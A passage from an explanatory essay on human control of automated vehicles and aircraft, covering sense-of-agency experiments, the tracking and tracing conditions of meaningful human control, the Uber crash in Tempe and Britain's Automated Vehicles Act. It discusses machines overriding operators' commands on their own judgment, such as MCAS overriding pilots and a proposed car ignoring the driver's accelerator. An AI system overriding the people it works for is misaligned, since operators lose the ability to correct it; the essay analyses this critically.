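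The tasks may explain the different results. Participants steered the robot continuously and could see an arrow showing its direction, so the display may have added little. In supervision, a message can be the only advance sign of what the machine will do. This suggests that announcements matter most to a driver who is not steering, such as one whose Level 2 car is about to change lanes.

A stronger sense of agency can accompany better performance without causing it. A message that the aircraft is about to turn left gives the operator useful information, which could improve performance whether or not it changes how the operator feels. To test whether the feeling itself helps, researchers would have to change it without giving participants extra information or help. The experiment with the dot did not do this either, because the computer discarded mistakes, which improved both performance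 and the sense of agency.

The group's later work points to a possible drawback. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid a moving cloud of dots, and a computer sometimes imposed the choice. When the computer also reported how confident it was, participants had a stronger sense of agency and performed better, but they also reported putting less mental effort into the task. Lower effort is efficient while the computer is right, but it could hinder a supervisor whose main job is to notice when the computer is wrong.

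Vantrepotte and colleagues then varied how often the computer was right. They analysed data from 34 participants, who each completed 432 trials. The computer's reliability affected the sense of agency only when the computer reported its confidence, so these reports seem to have helped people adjust to the quality of the help. However, they measured the sense of agency only by interval estimates, so this conclusion depends on the disputed link between binding and agency. Participants had to follow the imposed choices, so the experiment could not test whether anyone would have stopped a bad one.

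Driving studies have also begun to measure the feeling of control during handoffs. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested 33 people in a simulator to examine how transitions of control affected their sense of agency, perceived danger, trust in the car and agreement with its decisions to hand over. Asking about agreement is useful because a driver may feel fully in control after a handoff and still think it came at a bad moment. All four measures are drivers' own impressions, so they would have to be compared with steering, braking and gaze to show whether drivers who feel in control also drive better.

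For now, there is good reason to announce what a machine will do next, but little reason to treat a stronger feeling of control as proof that the operator could take over. Some systems that ignore operators' commands would get the best score on an interface test that measured only how much control people felt.

### Tracking and tracing

The sense of agency also affects whether people feel responsible. Pagliari and colleagues describe experiments in which people who acted under orders felt less agency than those who chose freely. People who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If the same happens when a remote assistant advises a robotaxi and the car decides what to do, perhaps nobody involved will feel fully responsible for the result. Legal and moral responsibility need a basis that does not depend on how anyone felt.

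One candidate is *meaningful human control*. Flemisch and colleagues recount that the term came from a debate over how much control people should keep over weapons that can act autonomously. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Tiebosch (2024) explains in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. A self-driving car meets this condition at a junction if its behaviour fits the driver's route and concern for safety, even though the driver is not steering. *Tracing* requires at least one identifiable person who understands the system well enough and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

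Tiebosch gives an example that satisfies tracking but not tracing. Mark, who has no medical training, tells a diagnostic system to examine a patient. The system does as Mark wants but makes a wrong diagnosis, and the treatment harms the patient. Tracing requires someone who could have judged the diagnosis and the tests behind it, which Mark could not do. It would therefore be unfair to hold Mark morally responsible just for being the only person there.

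The tracking condition allows a machine to ignore a command. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank human reasons by how directly they relate to an action. Wanting to lock a door is a *proximal* reason, while wanting to keep burglars out is a *distal* one. In one version of their proposal, the system acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. A car in front of a house could therefore ignore an accelerator pressed to the floor because the driver does not want to kill anyone. This would count as more human control than obeying the driver would.

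However, the machine has to determine correctly what the distal reason requires. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was meant to serve every pilot's goal of avoiding a stall, but when a sensor was faulty, it overrode the pilots' correct commands. A system satisfies the tracking condition only if it actually responds to human reasons when it matters, whatever its designers intended.

Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition, because people feel in control when a system serves their goals, even if it ignores some of their commands. The experiment with the dot fits this well. But Pagliari and colleagues also describe a semi-automatic system whose operators felt strongly in control when it helped with their path, and considerably less so when it helped directly with their goal. Serving the operators' goal was evidently not enough to keep that feeling strong.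 These experiments show only when people *feel* in control.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a vehicle. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the seconds before the collision.

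| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its braking for a second |
| About 1 | The operator, who has been looking down towards a phone, looks up |
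| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone with a stake in its behaviour wanted it not to hit people, and it had detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away. But its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the object, which made her path hard to predict. Uber had programmed the one-second pause to avoid needless hard braking after false alarms. The car responded to that reason but not to the far more important one of not hitting people. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

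Tracing leads to several people, who had different knowledge and different opportunities to prevent the crash.

| Who | What they could have done | What they knew or should have known |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Watch the road and brake | An experimental car needs constant supervision |
| Uber's engineers | Let the car brake sooner, or leave Volvo's system on | The car depended on the operator in an emergency |
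| Uber's managers | Keep a second person in the car, or check regularly for phone use | People stop paying attention to automation that usually works |

Uber had assigned two people to each car but reduced this to one a few months before the crash. Its managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. The person who best understood the system's limits was probably one of the engineers or managers rather than the operator.

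Only the operator in the car, however, was convicted of a crime. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family, but a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company with a crime.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", predicted this pattern. She argued from earlier cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447, that control over complex systems has spread across many people and machines, but people still assign responsibility as if one person were at the controls. They therefore blame the nearest human, even one who had only limited control. While a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by leaving the operator to take the blame.

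The Tempe crash fits Elish's account of where blame goes better than it fits the idea of a blameless operator. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had the authority to brake and was able to until the last seconds, so some responsibility was fair under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. It is harder to defend holding nobody else criminally responsible.

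The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It criticised Arizona's oversight of automated-vehicle tests as well. Safety investigators can cover this range of failures more easily than a criminal court can, because they look for everything that would prevent the next crash and do not have to prove anyone guilty.

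Tracking and tracing are valuable to designers mainly because they explain what was wrong with the arrangement before the crash. They are less useful afterwards, because tracing requires at least one suitable person but gives no rule for dividing responsibility when there are several, as in the Tempe crash.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle part of this division in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving vehicles to pass a "self-driving test". According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* (2026), a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to intervene immediately. That excludes Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise. It would also have excluded the arrangement in Tempe, which relied on a person watching the road.

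In a car that may need to return control, the person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* when the self-driving feature is on. According to Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* (2026), this person is not responsible for how the car drives itself. Responsibility lies with the company behind the feature, called the *authorised self-driving entity*. The user keeps other duties, including being able to respond when the car signals them to take over, as Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* (2026) points out.

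The Act calls such a request a transition demand. It starts a transition period, equivalent to the time budget discussed earlier, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and then take control. The user remains protected from prosecution for how the car drives until they take over or the period ends.

| Stage | Who is driving | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feature is on | The person | The person |
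| Feature on, no demand | The car | The company |
| Transition period, before takeover | The car | The company |
| After the person takes over | The person | The person |
| Period over, nobody has taken over | The car, which should deal with the situation safely | The person loses their immunity; the company still answers to the regulator for the system |

Suppose the transition period is ten seconds. If the car runs a red light four seconds after demanding that the user take over, while the user is still putting away a laptop, the user is not liable. If the user grabs the wheel after three seconds and the car runs the light a second later, the user was driving. The company's responsibility also differs from a driver's. A regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not face an ordinary charge of careless driving.

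Users have a reason not to hurry, because they remain protected for the whole period unless they take over. That may prevent some hasty takeovers, but someone who steps in early to avert a danger could be penalised for it. British law on careless driving compares a driver with a competent and careful one in the same circumstances, so a court could allow for the driver having had control for only a second, though it is uncertain how much allowance courts will make.

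The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. A user who has fallen asleep regains a driver's legal duties while unable to perform them. The best justification, as with a drunk driver, is that the user could have chosen to stay fit to respond. This does not apply to a user who has had a stroke, so a fair prosecution would have to distinguish between the two cases.

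The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals separately with compensation for victims. The insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove who was in control, but insurers will still want to know. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to the vehicle's data as one of the most significant unresolved issues, because liability depends on whether the person or the system was driving at the time, and a user's memory of feeling in control would be poor evidence of that.

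The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee vehicles on journeys with nobody on board who could take over, and that operator must deal with problems a driver would once have handled. If a delivery van sets off with mud over a sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle, investigators may ask who allowed it to leave the depot as well as whether its software failed. This makes it harder to place all the blame on one remote employee, though the company that runs the fleet and the supplier of the driving system may still blame each other.

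Much of this has yet to take effect. Many of the Act's provisions were not in force in January 2026. The government has since consulted on ten safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* gives the closing date as 9 September 2026. Later that month, insurers were still waiting for a further consultation on the wider framework and expected broader deployment of approved vehicles from 2027.
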